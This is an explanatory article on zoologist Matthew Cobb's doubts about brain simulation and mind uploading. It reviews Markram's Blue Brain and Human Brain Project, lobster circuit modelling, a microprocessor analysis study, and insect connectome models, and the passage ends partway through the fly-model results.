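# Matthew Cobb on brain simulation, whole-brain emulation and mind uploading

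## Who is Matthew Cobb, and what does he doubt?

Matthew Cobb is a British zoologist and historian of science, now professor emeritus at the University of Manchester. His book *The Idea of the Brain* (2020) is a history of attempts to work out what brains do. In it he argues that neuroscience has collected far more data than it can explain, and that comparing the brain to a computer may soon stop being useful. He also criticizes some ambitions associated with that comparison. One is to explain the brain by simulating it on a supercomputer, as two projects led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram set out to do. Another is to copy a particular person's brain, and perhaps the person's mind, into software.

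Cobb earned his doctorate in psychology and genetics at the University of Sheffield, where he studied the courtship of fruit flies. He then worked in France, studying the sense of smell in fruit-fly larvae and later in ants, before moving to Manchester in 2002. Smell was still his "day job" when Deborah Kalb (2020) interviewed him for *Q&A with Matthew Cobb*. He has also written history alongside his research. Nautilus' *Matthew Cobb*, an author page from December 2025, lists seven books, including a biography of Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA and turned to neuroscience in the 1970s.

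Cobb, who spent his career studying small brains, thinks neuroscientists should work out how very small brains function first and then apply what they learn to larger ones. The science writer Brian Hayes reviewed the book in *Making Sense of the Brain* (American Scientist, 2020). His one serious complaint was that Cobb shies away from the mathematical and computational side of the subject and in places admits that he does not fully follow it.

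### Neurons, connectomes and three different goals

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells through branching arms called dendrites. If those signals excite the neuron enough, a short electrical pulse, or spike, runs down a long fibre called the axon. The branches at the axon's far end release chemicals that cross a tiny gap, at a junction called a synapse, and make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Some of the chemicals spread more widely and act over seconds or minutes, so the same network can behave differently from one moment to the next. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections.

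A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Cobb writes in *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* (2021) that two researchers coined the word separately in 2005, though the first such map, of a small worm called *C. elegans*, dates from 1986. People also use the word for much coarser maps. The American Human Connectome Project used brain scans to trace bundles of nerve fibres between regions, at a scale too coarse to show single cells. Cobb points out that a simple wiring diagram, even one that includes every cell, does not record how strong each synapse is, and that differences in strength can make one animal behave differently from another.

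People who talk about putting brains into computers often run three goals together:

- A *brain simulation* is a computer model that calculates the activity of neurons and their connections over time. It can serve any purpose and use any level of detail, and it need not match any individual animal. A model of thirty neurons counts.
- A *whole-brain emulation* has to reproduce one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Average figures for the species will not do, so somebody has to measure that brain.
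- *Mind uploading* is the proposed copying or transfer of a person's mind to a computer by emulating the person's brain.

Mind uploading assumes both that a brain can be emulated and that the emulation would be the same conscious person. Someone could accept that a perfect emulation is possible and still deny that it would be conscious, or that it would be the same person. The practical demands are also heavy. *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?*, a neuroscientist's 2025 explainer from Georgia Tech, describes the first step as scanning and mapping the brain's complete three-dimensional structure. The computer would then have to simulate senses and surroundings very accurately, because people deprived of their senses suffer badly. According to the explainer, researchers don't yet have the computing power or the knowledge to do this.

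Understanding a brain here means being able to explain how a network produces its activity and to predict what changing one part will do. Cobb holds neuroscience to almost the same standard. In his book, he judges that by this measure "we are still at the very beginning". When Kalb put that sentence to him, he replied that the brain had turned out to be far more complicated than anyone imagined.

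### Each age and its machine

Cobb (2021) opens *Mente e cervello*, the Italian edition of the book, with a lecture from 1665. The Danish anatomist Nicolaus Steno told a small gathering at Issy, south of Paris, that one should treat the brain as a machine and take it apart to learn what it does. Scientists have followed this advice ever since, mostly without having heard of Steno. But "machine" has meant different things at different times, and Cobb argues that each age has explained the brain in terms of its newest technology.

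In the early seventeenth century, René Descartes compared the nervous system to hydraulics. He had seen water pressure move statues in Parisian gardens, and he supposed that nerves worked in a similar way. When a flame touched the body, pressure would travel up to the brain, then bounce back and pull the limb away. Within a few decades experimenters had cut through nerves and found no such fluid. In the nineteenth century the comparison shifted to the telegraph. The inventor Alfred Smee took it literally and wrote in 1850 that whatever an animal sees, feels or hears "is telegraphed to the brain". The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal used telegraph wires to explain the parts of a single neuron, but he saw a problem with the overall comparison, because a telegraph network is rigid and brains change with exercise. The telephone exchange was less rigid, since operators could connect any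 line to any other, but a switchboard lacks even a simple feedback loop. Since the 1950s the comparison has been with the computer.

Ideas about the brain also influenced the design of the computer. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as an on-off logical switch and showed that networks of such switches could carry out simple logical operations. Two years later the mathematician John von Neumann drew on their paper when designing the modern computer. Cobb told the neuroscientist David Eagleman (2025), in the podcast interview *Why has the brain always been our hardest puzzle?*, that von Neumann pitched his computer to the American government as one built like the brain. Cobb told Quanta Magazine that McCulloch and Pitts's theory was "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired.

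Cobb told Kalb that he had planned a fairly straightforward chronological account, and that the machine comparisons emerged as he looked for something to hold the material together. The run of discarded comparisons is some reason to expect that the current one, with the computer, will be discarded too. It could equally be a record of improvement, in which each comparison captured something the previous one had missed. Cobb partly accepts this. He writes in his Introduction, which TÜV SÜD's *Genealogy of the brain* prints in English in shortened form, that the brain is not a computer but is "more like a computer than it is like a clock". He objects that people who hold tightly to a metaphor limit the questions they can ask. When they view the brain as a device that waits for input and processes it, they forget that it is an active organ in a body, with an evolutionary past.

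Cobb is less sure about the newest candidate, the large language models behind chatbots. Eagleman suggested that they would give the next generation of scientists a new way of picturing the brain. Cobb conceded that Eagleman might well be right, but asked for "a bit more meat on it". He worried that nobody can say in detail how these models work, which makes them an awkward tool for explaining the brain.

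### Is the brain a computer?

Cobb argues against the computer comparison by pointing to several specific differences between brains and computers. Neurons do not signal only in zeros and ones. He described to Quanta Magazine a maggot neuron that detects when the body stretches. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires faster the more the animal stretches, so its signal indicates how much the body has stretched as well as whether it has. Brains also evolved over more than five hundred million years and were not designed, so Cobb sees little reason to expect them to work like things people build.

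In 2025, Cobb told Eagleman that if the microphone were removed from the computer he was speaking through, Eagleman would stop hearing him, because no other part would rewire itself to use the camera instead. Yet some adults have recovered completely from terrible stroke damage. Cobb added that such recoveries are very rare and that strokes are in general "pretty bad news". He concluded from the brain's greater flexibility that brains and computers are "a different order of thing".

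The example shows that a brain is unlike a laptop, but it is weaker evidence about machines in general, because some machines survive losses that would cripple a brain. In his earlier paper *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*, Cobb discusses the internet as a possible metaphor for the brain and finds that it fails for the opposite reason. Engineers designed the internet to keep working when key parts are gone, whereas damage to certain areas of the brain can eliminate a function completely.

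Hayes's objection is more fundamental. He agrees with Cobb that there has been no major new idea about how the brain works in half a century, and he accepts that brains contain no silicon and do no binary arithmetic. He still holds that brains are literally computers, just as hearts are pumps. Calling the heart a pump describes what it does and implies nothing about what it is made of. Hayes thinks the brain computes in the same sense and, unless something "spooky" is going on in our heads, faces the same limits as any other machine on what it can compute. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2015) had already used the same comparison in *The sooner we can figure out what kind of computer the brain is*, and drew from it the practical advice in his title.

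Much of this disagreement is about what "computer" means. Computer scientists tend to call anything a computer if it could in principle carry out any computation, whatever it is made of. Even a person with a pencil and enough paper meets that definition, and under it Hayes is right. In everyday speech, a computer is a device that somebody builds and then programs. A brain is not, so Cobb is right in that sense.

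Neither answer settles whether a brain can be simulated. Forecasters simulate the weather every day, although the weather is not a computer. A digital machine can represent a graded signal like the maggot's to whatever precision the programmer chooses. If Cobb's scepticism about simulation and emulation is sound, it has to rest on what scientists do not know about brains, and most of his scepticism does rest on that.

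### What he expects, and what he doubts

Cobb is a materialist who does not think there is anything in the mind beyond the workings of the brain. In the Introduction to *Mente e cervello*, he concedes that this may offend our deepest feelings, but insists that there are only neurons, their connections and the substances that diffuse through the networks, and no disembodied person in the head watching the activity. He also predicts, in a passage quoted by American Scientist, that science "will eventually" solve the puzzle of consciousness, though he could not guess how. Hayes reasonably remarks that "eventually" could mean a long time.

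Cobb told Kalb he was confident that he would not live to see an explanation of how consciousness emerges from the human brain, and that he did not expect to see conscious machines. He said neither would come "for centuries". This forecast is about timing and leaves the possibility open. Science News' *'The Idea of the Brain' explores the evolution of neuroscience* reports that the futures he sketches at the end of the book include the creation of conscious machines and the chance that there is no theory of the brain to find.

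One half of the forecast could be right and the other wrong. If engineers have to understand consciousness before they can build it, slow progress in understanding it will delay a conscious machine. But engineers do build things they cannot explain, and Cobb's favourite example is modern AI. They could in principle build a conscious machine the same way, and it might be hard to tell that they had.

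The argument over conscious machines has since become more heated and remains unsettled. In 2026 the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Nature* that AI running on silicon is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. The geneticist Kevin Mitchell (2026), in *Could AI become conscious?*, agreed with them about present systems but thought their claim about future ones was a stretch. The neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objected that they define intelligence so broadly, as "doing, or performing functions", that it includes every ability a cognitive scientist could measure. On that definition, it is hard to see what a machine could do that would count as evidence of consciousness. Cobb's position is milder than the one in *Nature* because it does not depend on machines being made of silicon.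 It is also harder to test, because researchers have not agreed on what they would be looking for. He made a similar point in 2025, when he told Eagleman that the field needed more data on consciousness "so we can actually agree what we're studying".

His doubt about emulation and uploading is separate. He mentions uploading in half a sentence of the Introduction, where he lists being "uploaded into a computer" with mind-reading and the detection of criminals as "far-fetched" things that new technology promises or threatens. He gives no date there. The closest he comes is in *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*, where he expects that applying a theory of neural networks to the human wiring diagram will be "the work of centuries". That estimate is for understanding the human brain. It applies to emulation only if people must understand a brain before they can copy it, which believers in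 emulation deny.

Cobb's remaining doubt is that large simulations, even if they ran perfectly, might not help their makers explain why they behaved as they did. He holds that a wiring diagram, however detailed, is not enough without a theory of how the network functions, and he thinks it a mistake to begin looking for that theory in the brains of humans or other mammals. He would rather start with networks small enough for researchers to know every cell, such as the thirty or so neurons in a lobster's stomach or the brain of a maggot. Markram had taken the opposite approach, and had been pursuing it for fifteen years by the time Cobb's book came out.

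## What did Markram's brain projects promise, and what did they deliver?

Markram started from a complaint that Cobb shares. In Lehrer's *Out of the Blue* (2008), Markram says that scientists were "literally drowning in data" and had virtually no idea how the details connected. He proposed to put all the details into one computer model of a mammal's brain and see what it did. He had made his name as an experimenter by showing that a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on exactly when the neurons on either side of it fire. But by the mid-1990s, according to Waldrop's *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism*, he had decided that another 25 or 30 years of such experiments would not tell him how the brain works.

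In 2002 Markram moved to the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL). In 2005 EPFL installed an IBM Blue Gene, then the fastest type of supercomputer in the world, and he launched the Blue Brain Project to simulate pieces of rodent brain in cellular detail.

### How Blue Brain built a piece of rat brain

Blue Brain's method was bottom-up simulation. The modellers begin with measured cells and synapses and hope that higher functions will appear when the model runs. They work in this order:

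1. Record from real neurons. Experimenters keep slices of a young rat's brain alive in a dish and press the tip of a tiny glass pipette against a cell to measure its voltage. They also stain cells and trace their shapes in three dimensions. Markram's data came from some 20,000 experiments.
2. Sort the neurons into types. Ramaswamy, Courcol and colleagues (2015), in *The neocortical microcircuit collaboration portal*, list 55 types by shape and 11 by electrical behaviour, which combine into 207.
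3. Model each type as hundreds of small electrical compartments. Each compartment has a single voltage, which changes as current flows in from neighbouring compartments, from synapses and through ion channels, the protein pores in a neuron's membrane. The computer works out all the currents, updates every voltage, and repeats this for the next fraction of a millisecond.
4. Place the cells. Software fills a block of virtual cortex with model neurons, in roughly the numbers that anatomists have found in each layer.
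5. Infer the wiring. The software finds the places where one cell's axon comes close to another's dendrites. It then turns just enough of them into synapses to match measured averages, such as the number of synapses that one neuron usually makes on another.
6. Run the whole block on a supercomputer, using a simulation program called NEURON.

By the end of 2005 the team had simulated one neuron. By 2008 it had linked about 10,000 simulated neurons into a model of a cortical column, a tube of tissue that runs through the depth of the cortex. When the team gave the column a simulated electrical pulse, spikes spread between its layers and continued after the pulse stopped. Markram (2012) stressed that nobody had programmed this behaviour into the model.

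Blue Brain's weak point was that it had to infer the wiring between neurons, and wrong wiring would make the simulation wrong. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung praised the realism of Markram's simulated neurons but wrote that it was not clear how to connect them, because nobody yet had a connectome of any piece of cortex. Blue Brain relied on Peters' Rule, which holds that axons and dendrites collide by accident and that each contact becomes a synapse with some fixed probability. Researchers had already found violations of the rule, and Seung expected many more.

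By its own figures, the Blue Brain team had to infer most kinds of connection between neurons. Neurons of 55 shapes could in theory form 3,025 kinds of connection, of which 1,941 are geometrically possible in the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that experimenters had characterized only around 1 per cent of them. Markram did not dispute the gap, but replied that he did not need to measure every connection, because a brain grows from a far smaller set of rules, which his team could learn.

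Blue Brain later tested that reply with a much larger model of rat cortex, described in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*. The model has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The modellers asked how much of the wiring follows from the shapes and positions of the cells alone. Shape and position were enough to reproduce which cells one class of inhibitory neuron connects to, but two other classes needed extra rules. Seung's suspicion was therefore sound, though part of the evidence for it came from the kind of model-building he was criticizing.

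The project's best-known result, *Reconstruction and simulation of neocortical microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, October 2015), describes a simulated block of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses, with a volume of 0.29 cubic millimetres. The researchers repeated a range of laboratory experiments on it, some first done on brain slices and some on living animals, and got matching results without adjusting the model to fit. This counts in the model's favour, because a modeller with so many numbers to adjust could match almost any single experiment by tuning them. The team also found that the network switches sharply between a state in which neurons fire together and one in which they do not.

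Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist, doubted that such states showed the model was working like a brain. He wrote in *How Blue is the Sky?* (2021) that other modellers had seen similar activity in large simulations whatever the level of biological detail. He also cited a review by Christof Koch and Michael Buice, which he took to show that much of the fine detail was probably irrelevant to some of the model's key predictions. If he is right, the 2015 model is an impressive collection of data but weak evidence that anyone needs to simulate neurons down to their ion channels. The model was also small, with about one neuron for every 6,500 in a rat's brain, by Markram's own figure of 200 million.

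### "Within 10 years"

On 22 July 2009, when the team's published milestone was still that column of 10,000 neurons, Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he was going to simulate the human brain. "We can do it within 10 years," he said (Orbiter, 2019). He added that if it worked, he would send a hologram to talk to the audience. Noah Hutton, a young film-maker, had dropped the idea of a documentary about neuroscience because every scientist he could find told him the deepest answers might be centuries away. Markram's talk changed his mind, he recalls in the resulting film, *In Silico* (transcript, Film Platform, 2024).

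Later in 2009 a rival group at IBM announced that it had simulated a cat's brain. Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer that this was a "scam", and copied in reporters. The IBM group's model neurons were much simpler than his. Seung thought the letter cast doubt on Markram's work as well. Anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and say the result is like a brain, and Markram had given no clear criterion for judging whether his own model was getting closer to a real one.

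Meanwhile the European Union was preparing to put about €1 billion into each of two ten-year research programmes. Markram sat on the advisory group that endorsed the scheme, then organized his own bid, the Human Brain Project. A chart in his 2012 *Scientific American* article gave 2014 as the date for a complete rodent brain and 2023 for a complete human brain.

Other neuroscientists got their first real chance to question Markram at a meeting in Bern in January 2012. Kevan Martin, of the Institute for Neuroinformatics in Zurich, pointed out in an e-mail to Waldrop that the simulated cortex had no inputs from sense organs, no outputs to the rest of the brain and almost no interesting behaviour. Markram had discovered neuroscience as a student in the laboratory of Rodney Douglas, Martin's co-director. Douglas granted that progress sometimes needs visionaries. "But what if they're passionately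 wrong?" he asked. Another researcher at the institute worried about what politicians would say in ten years, when the predictions had not come true.

The European Commission chose the project in 2013 anyway. The project it had agreed to fund was broader than the one in the TED talk. Alain Destexhe, a founding member of the project, estimates in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain* (2021) that detailed simulation of the human brain made up "perhaps 10%" of the budget and effort. The rest went to simpler models, brain atlases, databases, robotics, medical informatics and computer chips that imitate neurons. Destexhe says it is simply wrong to describe the project's goal as simulating the whole human brain cell by cell, and blames journalists and critics who had barely read the proposal. But anyone could have got that idea from Markram's 2012 article, in which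 he described a complete simulation of the human brain and wrote that building it "is the goal of the Human Brain Project".

### The revolt of 2014

The open break began in March 2014, when the three directors, Markram, Karlheinz Meier and Richard Frackowiak, decided to expel the cognitive neuroscientists, who study abilities such as perception and memory. Destexhe, who hosted the Paris meeting where the vote took place, writes that nearly half the project opposed the decision and that the reasons for it are still obscure.

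An open letter to the European Commission followed on 7 July. Haueis and Slaby write in *Brain in the Shell* that the signatories called for reform and threatened to boycott the project unless an independent panel reviewed it. They wanted large sums to go to individual researchers through competitive grants. Peter Dayan, who directed computational neuroscience at University College London, told the *Guardian* that trying to build a larger-scale simulation of the human brain was "radically premature". Freethought Blogs' *What are you going to simulate?* (2014) quoted the remark the same day.

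Accounts differ on the letter's date and the number of people who signed it. Haueis and Slaby date it to 7 June. This is probably a mistake, because the public argument broke out in the second week of July, and Nautilus' *The Big Problem With “Big Science” Ventures—Like the Human Brain Project* also dates the letter to July. Haueis and Slaby report over 750 signatures. Hutton, writing later in Scientific American, reports over 800, most likely because people kept signing.

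A *Guardian* comment piece from the same week, reprinted as NeuroBanter's *The Human Brain Project risks becoming a missed opportunity*, returned to Seung's complaint about criteria. Neuroscientists had not agreed on what it would mean to simulate a brain, whereas geneticists had agreed on what it would mean to sequence the genome, and physicists on what it would mean to find the Higgs boson.

The Commission brought in a mediator, Wolfgang Marquardt. After he reported, the project's board took over the powers of its three directors, which ended Markram's leadership. The new management brought cognitive neuroscience back through an open call for partners, and the board later elected the neuroscientist Katrin Amunts as its chair. The EU also asked that the project separate from Blue Brain.

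Destexhe suspects that ego and personal conflicts with Markram drove the critics. This is hard to reconcile with his own account of the Paris vote, in which many of the project's members sided against the directors. He confirms that the Human Brain Project gave up trying to simulate the human brain at the level of single cells. Its later whole-brain models treat each small region as one unit with an average level of activity, and some run on a laptop.

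### How the projects ended, and what they cost

The Human Brain Project closed in September 2023. It had been promised €1 billion, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. The project's own *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023) puts the actual total at €607 million, including contributions from partner institutions. The EU's share was €406 million, according to the notice for the *Final Human Brain Project Summit*.

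Blue Brain ended in December 2024. Most of its money came from Switzerland. The board that oversees EPFL asked the Swiss parliament for 75 million francs for 2013 to 2016, more than ten times the project's budget at the time, though this was not necessarily the amount spent. Frégnac reports that by 2021 Blue Brain had moved its official end-point to 2050. Neither project produced the simulated human brain that Markram had promised.

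The two projects did produce other things. The Human Brain Project created EBRAINS, an online research infrastructure with shared data and tools for scientists. The project's own brochure gives a total of more than 2,500 publications, while BioTechniques' *The Human Brain Project* gives totals of over 3,000 papers and more than 160 digital tools. The European Commission credits the project with better methods for treating people who have lost consciousness, developed in Milan, and with a technology from Amsterdam that restores some sight to blind people. None of this can have depended on a simulated human brain, because none existed. Blue Brain left its rat circuit, its cell models and the later 4.2-million-neuron model for anyone to use.

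### Cobb's verdict and the modellers' defence

Cobb gave his verdict in 2020, while both projects were still running. The neurosurgeon Henry Marsh, reviewing *The Idea of the Brain* in *The mysteries of the brain* (2020), reports that Cobb doubts "Big Science" will achieve much. Marsh also calls the Human Brain Project "infamous for promising much that has yet to be delivered", but the wording is his. The podcast NOUS, in its description of an interview with Cobb, says the project "spectacularly failed to live up to its own rhetoric". This may be the host's summary, but it is accurate as a comparison with the TED talk.

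The description also includes a proposal to support a "Maggot Brain project", which fits Cobb's preference for small brains. Markram had allowed ten years for simulating a human brain, but Cobb predicts in the book, according to American Scientist, that understanding a maggot's brain will take 50.

Markram defends his approach by arguing that building a model of the brain is a way to learn about it. In his 2012 article he argued that modellers need not solve the brain's mysteries before they start. They put in what they know, run the model and compare its behaviour with experiments. If the two disagree, they recheck the data and the rules. If they agree, they add more detail. They also learn where knowledge is missing and which experiment to do next. This is a reasonable way to work, and the discovery that two classes of neuron needed extra wiring rules is a fair example of its success.

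It does make failure hard to recognize, though. Frégnac quotes Markram as saying that, in the worst case, one could conclude that "all you put into the model was not enough". The modellers would then know that something was missing, but with so many linked quantities in the model, they would not know what it was.

Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues, writing from inside the Human Brain Project, offered a more modest defence in *The scientific case for brain simulations* (2019). They separate the model from the simulator. A model is a set of equations with every number filled in, which makes it a hypothesis about how some piece of brain is built. A simulator is software that can run many rival models. They compare simulators to calculus, which Newton needed to work out how the planets would move under his law of gravity. Had his predictions been wrong, he could have kept the calculus and tried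 another law. Similarly, researchers can run several candidate circuits, predict the spikes or brain waves each would produce, and drop those that do not match recordings.

Simulators can also be useful even if the model is wrong. When an electrode picks up several neurons at once, researchers rely on software to work out which cell fired each spike. They can test that software on simulated recordings, where they already know the answer.

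Everyone who wrote the paper worked on the Human Brain Project, so they had a stake in its reputation, but they concede a good deal to critics like Cobb. They write that there is no generally accepted theory of how large networks of neurons produce what brains do, and that the first big models can be no more than "plausible skeleton models". They deny that anyone will understand the brain just by collecting data and putting it into a large simulator. They also say that extra biological detail does not in itself make a model more realistic, since much simpler model neurons reproduce recorded spikes very well.

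Their case for simulators is strong, but it does little to justify Markram's promises. NEURON and NEST, two of the project's main simulators, had each been in development for more than 25 years by 2019, so both are older than Blue Brain. Einevoll and colleagues ask for long-term funding to maintain and improve such software, at far less than the cost of running an observatory or a particle accelerator.

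## Why might a working simulation fail to explain the brain?

Cobb's reasons for doubting that even a perfect simulation would explain the brain go roughly like this:

1. Scientists can know every cell in a circuit, and every connection between the cells, and still not know how the circuit produces its activity.
2. Computer models have not closed the gap, because researchers cannot use them to predict what will happen when one part of the circuit changes.
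3. If thirty neurons defeat everyone, millions will too, so neuroscientists should explain small brains before they try to simulate large ones.

### Thirty neurons in a lobster

A lobster grinds food in its stomach, using muscles that about 30 neurons drive in two different rhythms. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University, has spent her career studying these neurons. Cobb told Eagleman that she knows which genes they use, which chemicals they release and which hormones reach them. Yet he says she cannot explain why they produce only those two rhythms, when others seem possible in the models, or predict from experiments, models or both what altering one component will do. Marsh paraphrases the book's claim more mildly, as the "brutal fact" that the circuit's connectome does not *fully* explain what it does.

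Marder's laboratory found one reason for the difficulty. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled the part of the circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm, one of the two rhythms. In a lobster, three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order, and the cycle repeats about every second and a half. The researchers replaced each group with a single model neuron (a pacemaker, LP and PY) and connected the three with seven synapses.

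They then used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with a different mix of ion channels, which makes 150 combinations of neurons. Four of the synapses could take any of five strengths, from zero to very strong, and the three synapses onto PY could take any of six, which makes 5⁴ × 6³, or 135,000, combinations of synapses. The team simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits, which took several months.

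The three neurons fired in the right order in 4,047,375 of the circuits, or 20 per cent. The team then applied a stricter test, using recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the real rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, and kept only the model circuits that fell within the lobsters' range on all 15. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total.

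Suppose a modeller builds just one circuit and it passes all 15 tests. The tests rule out almost 98 per cent of the candidates but leave more than 450,000, and these differ widely. They include all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses range from absent to the strongest value tested. Two of the circuits have almost identical rhythms even though the properties that the researchers compared differ at least threefold. The modeller therefore has a working simulation but cannot tell from the rhythm alone whether a lobster's circuit works the same way.

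A complete wiring diagram would not be enough to explain a circuit either. Some of the 20 million circuits had the same synapses, with the same strengths, but produced very different rhythms because their neurons had different ion channels. To tell apart circuits that look the same, researchers have to disturb them. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a network of rhythmic neurons, which shifts the timing of their bursts and reveals how strongly they are connected. Predicting the effect of a change is therefore a harder test for a model than matching normal activity.

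The 2004 model was simple, and its authors called it only "semi-realistic". The figure of 2.2 per cent depends on which strengths they chose to try, so it isn't an estimate of anything in real lobsters. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether real circuits vary as much as the model ones do, and whether a database of models can answer that question. But even if every lobster had an identical circuit, a modeller still couldn't tell from the rhythm which circuit it was.

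The study also counts partly against Cobb, because it explained the order in which the neurons fire. The pacemaker inhibits both LP and PY, and each fires as it recovers. In the successful circuits, LP tends to receive its inhibition through a fast synapse and PY through a slow one, so LP recovers and fires first. This agrees with earlier measurements in real animals. The synapse from LP to PY was nearly always weak in the successful circuits, as it is in lobsters.

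The team got these explanations by comparing millions of simplified circuits rather than building one circuit in as much detail as possible. Marder has defended this approach, telling Nautilus that a model should be a simplified version that reveals general principles. Because nobody can measure everything, she said, a bottom-up simulation would contain made-up details and end up "as complex as the biological system, but wrong".

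Cobb's "cannot predict" is now a little too strong, because later modelling has predicted what kind of change is likely to stop the rhythm. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) used an extended version of the 2004 model and found that the rhythm survives changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own ion channels. This is still some way from predicting what will happen to a particular lobster if somebody alters a particular neuron.

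### A chip with no secrets

The trouble with the lobster may only be that the data are incomplete. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this idea on the MOS 6502, a chip that people already understand completely. It dates from the 1970s and ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed its surface through a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. They used this connectome to build a simulation that could run the original games. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor at every moment. They treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's behaviour and applied the standard methods of neuroscience.

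In one experiment they removed transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to the brain, and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. A careless researcher could conclude that one of these transistors was specific to Donkey Kong, but each is part of some simple device, such as a circuit that adds two digits, which one game needs at start-up and another does not.

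Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were side effects of the computation. A method for tracing influence between areas got some of the connections right but missed an obvious one. The most successful method, which analysed patterns across all the transistors at once, identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

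None of this gave the researchers what an engineering student learns about the chip, which is that it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out with a few standard units, stores the result and fetches the next. The simulation was as good as a simulation can be, but it did not supply that description. Cobb discussed the study with the host of NOUS, and the episode notes call it "brilliant".

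One obvious objection is that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. A small team designed the chip over a few years, whereas brains evolved. The chip has only one kind of transistor and does exactly the same thing every time, while brains have hundreds of kinds of neuron and can reorganize themselves after damage. The methods may also suit brains better, since brain areas seem to be more specialized than patches of a chip. Jonas and Kording raise most of these points themselves, but reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, and that methods which fail on it need other supporting evidence before anyone trusts them on a brain.

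Their reply is convincing about the methods, but the test was rather harsh. A video game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and the researchers recorded only the start-up. They concede that removing transistors would have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Neuroscientists try to design experiments that isolate one ability, although they seldom fully succeed. The study therefore shows that complete data and a perfect simulation do not by themselves provide an explanation, but better experiments on the same simulation might have produced one.

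### Starting with a maggot

Cobb prefers small brains partly because researchers could test theories on them. He told Kalb that some theorists "operate in a vacuum" because nobody knows enough about any brain to test their models. He expects work on maggots, worms and flies to provide that knowledge eventually, so that people with a grand theory of the human brain can first test it on an animal. The notes to his NOUS interview contain a blunter version of this demand, "Show me in a maggot!", in a passage on the theory that brains work by constantly predicting what they will sense.

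In 2020, Cobb estimated that understanding a maggot's brain would take 50 years. Three years later, Winding, Pedigo and colleagues published the map that such work needs. *The connectome of an insect brain* (2023) traces 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses in the brain of a newly hatched fruit-fly larva, which can already learn, remember and choose between actions.

In the textbook arrangement, one neuron's axon connects to another's dendrite, but a third of the synapses mapped in the maggot's brain were different, most often joining one axon to another. Signals also often loop back, especially in the neurons that carry information into and out of the maggot's learning centre. When Winding and colleagues compared the two halves of the brain, they found that strong connections, with ten or more synapses, nearly always had a counterpart on the other side, while those with only one or two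 synapses mostly did not. They could not tell whether these weak connections reflect chance in the animal's development or mistakes in the tracing.

Winding and colleagues describe the map as a basis for future experiments and theories, not as an explanation. It also comes from a single animal, as Elizabeth Barsotti, one of the team, pointed out in the University of Cambridge's *The secrets of our brains* (2024). She said that brain had taken ten years to image and analyse. She and her colleagues are now imaging more brains, from animals raised in different conditions, to find out what varies. When Eagleman suggested to Cobb in 2025 that even the complete wiring of a maggot had not revealed how its brain works, Cobb agreed and said that the field lacks ideas.

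### A fly model that makes predictions

By then a different group, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), had learned a good deal from a wiring diagram of the adult fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, they simulated about 127,400 neurons with very simple rules. Each model neuron has one voltage, which drifts back towards a resting level of −52 millivolts. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts fires and resets. When it fires, it pushes the voltage of every neuron it connects to up or down, depending on which chemical it probably releases, and the push is larger where there are more synapses. Every neuron follows the same equations, and none has a branching shape or its own mix of ion channels. The researchers adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, and took the rest from earlier work.

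The researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The motor neuron responded in every run when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, it responded in only 1 run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

Then they tested the model against living flies, bred so that a flash of light would activate one chosen type of neuron. They tested 106 types. The model had predicted that 11 of them would make the proboscis extend, and 10 did. It missed four others that also did. The model was right about 95 per cent of the types, but because only 14 had any effect, predicting no effect every time would have been right about 87 per cent. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, experiments agreed with 91 per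 cent. The figure is 84 per cent without the light experiment, which is a fairer measure because most of the answers in that experiment were "nothing".

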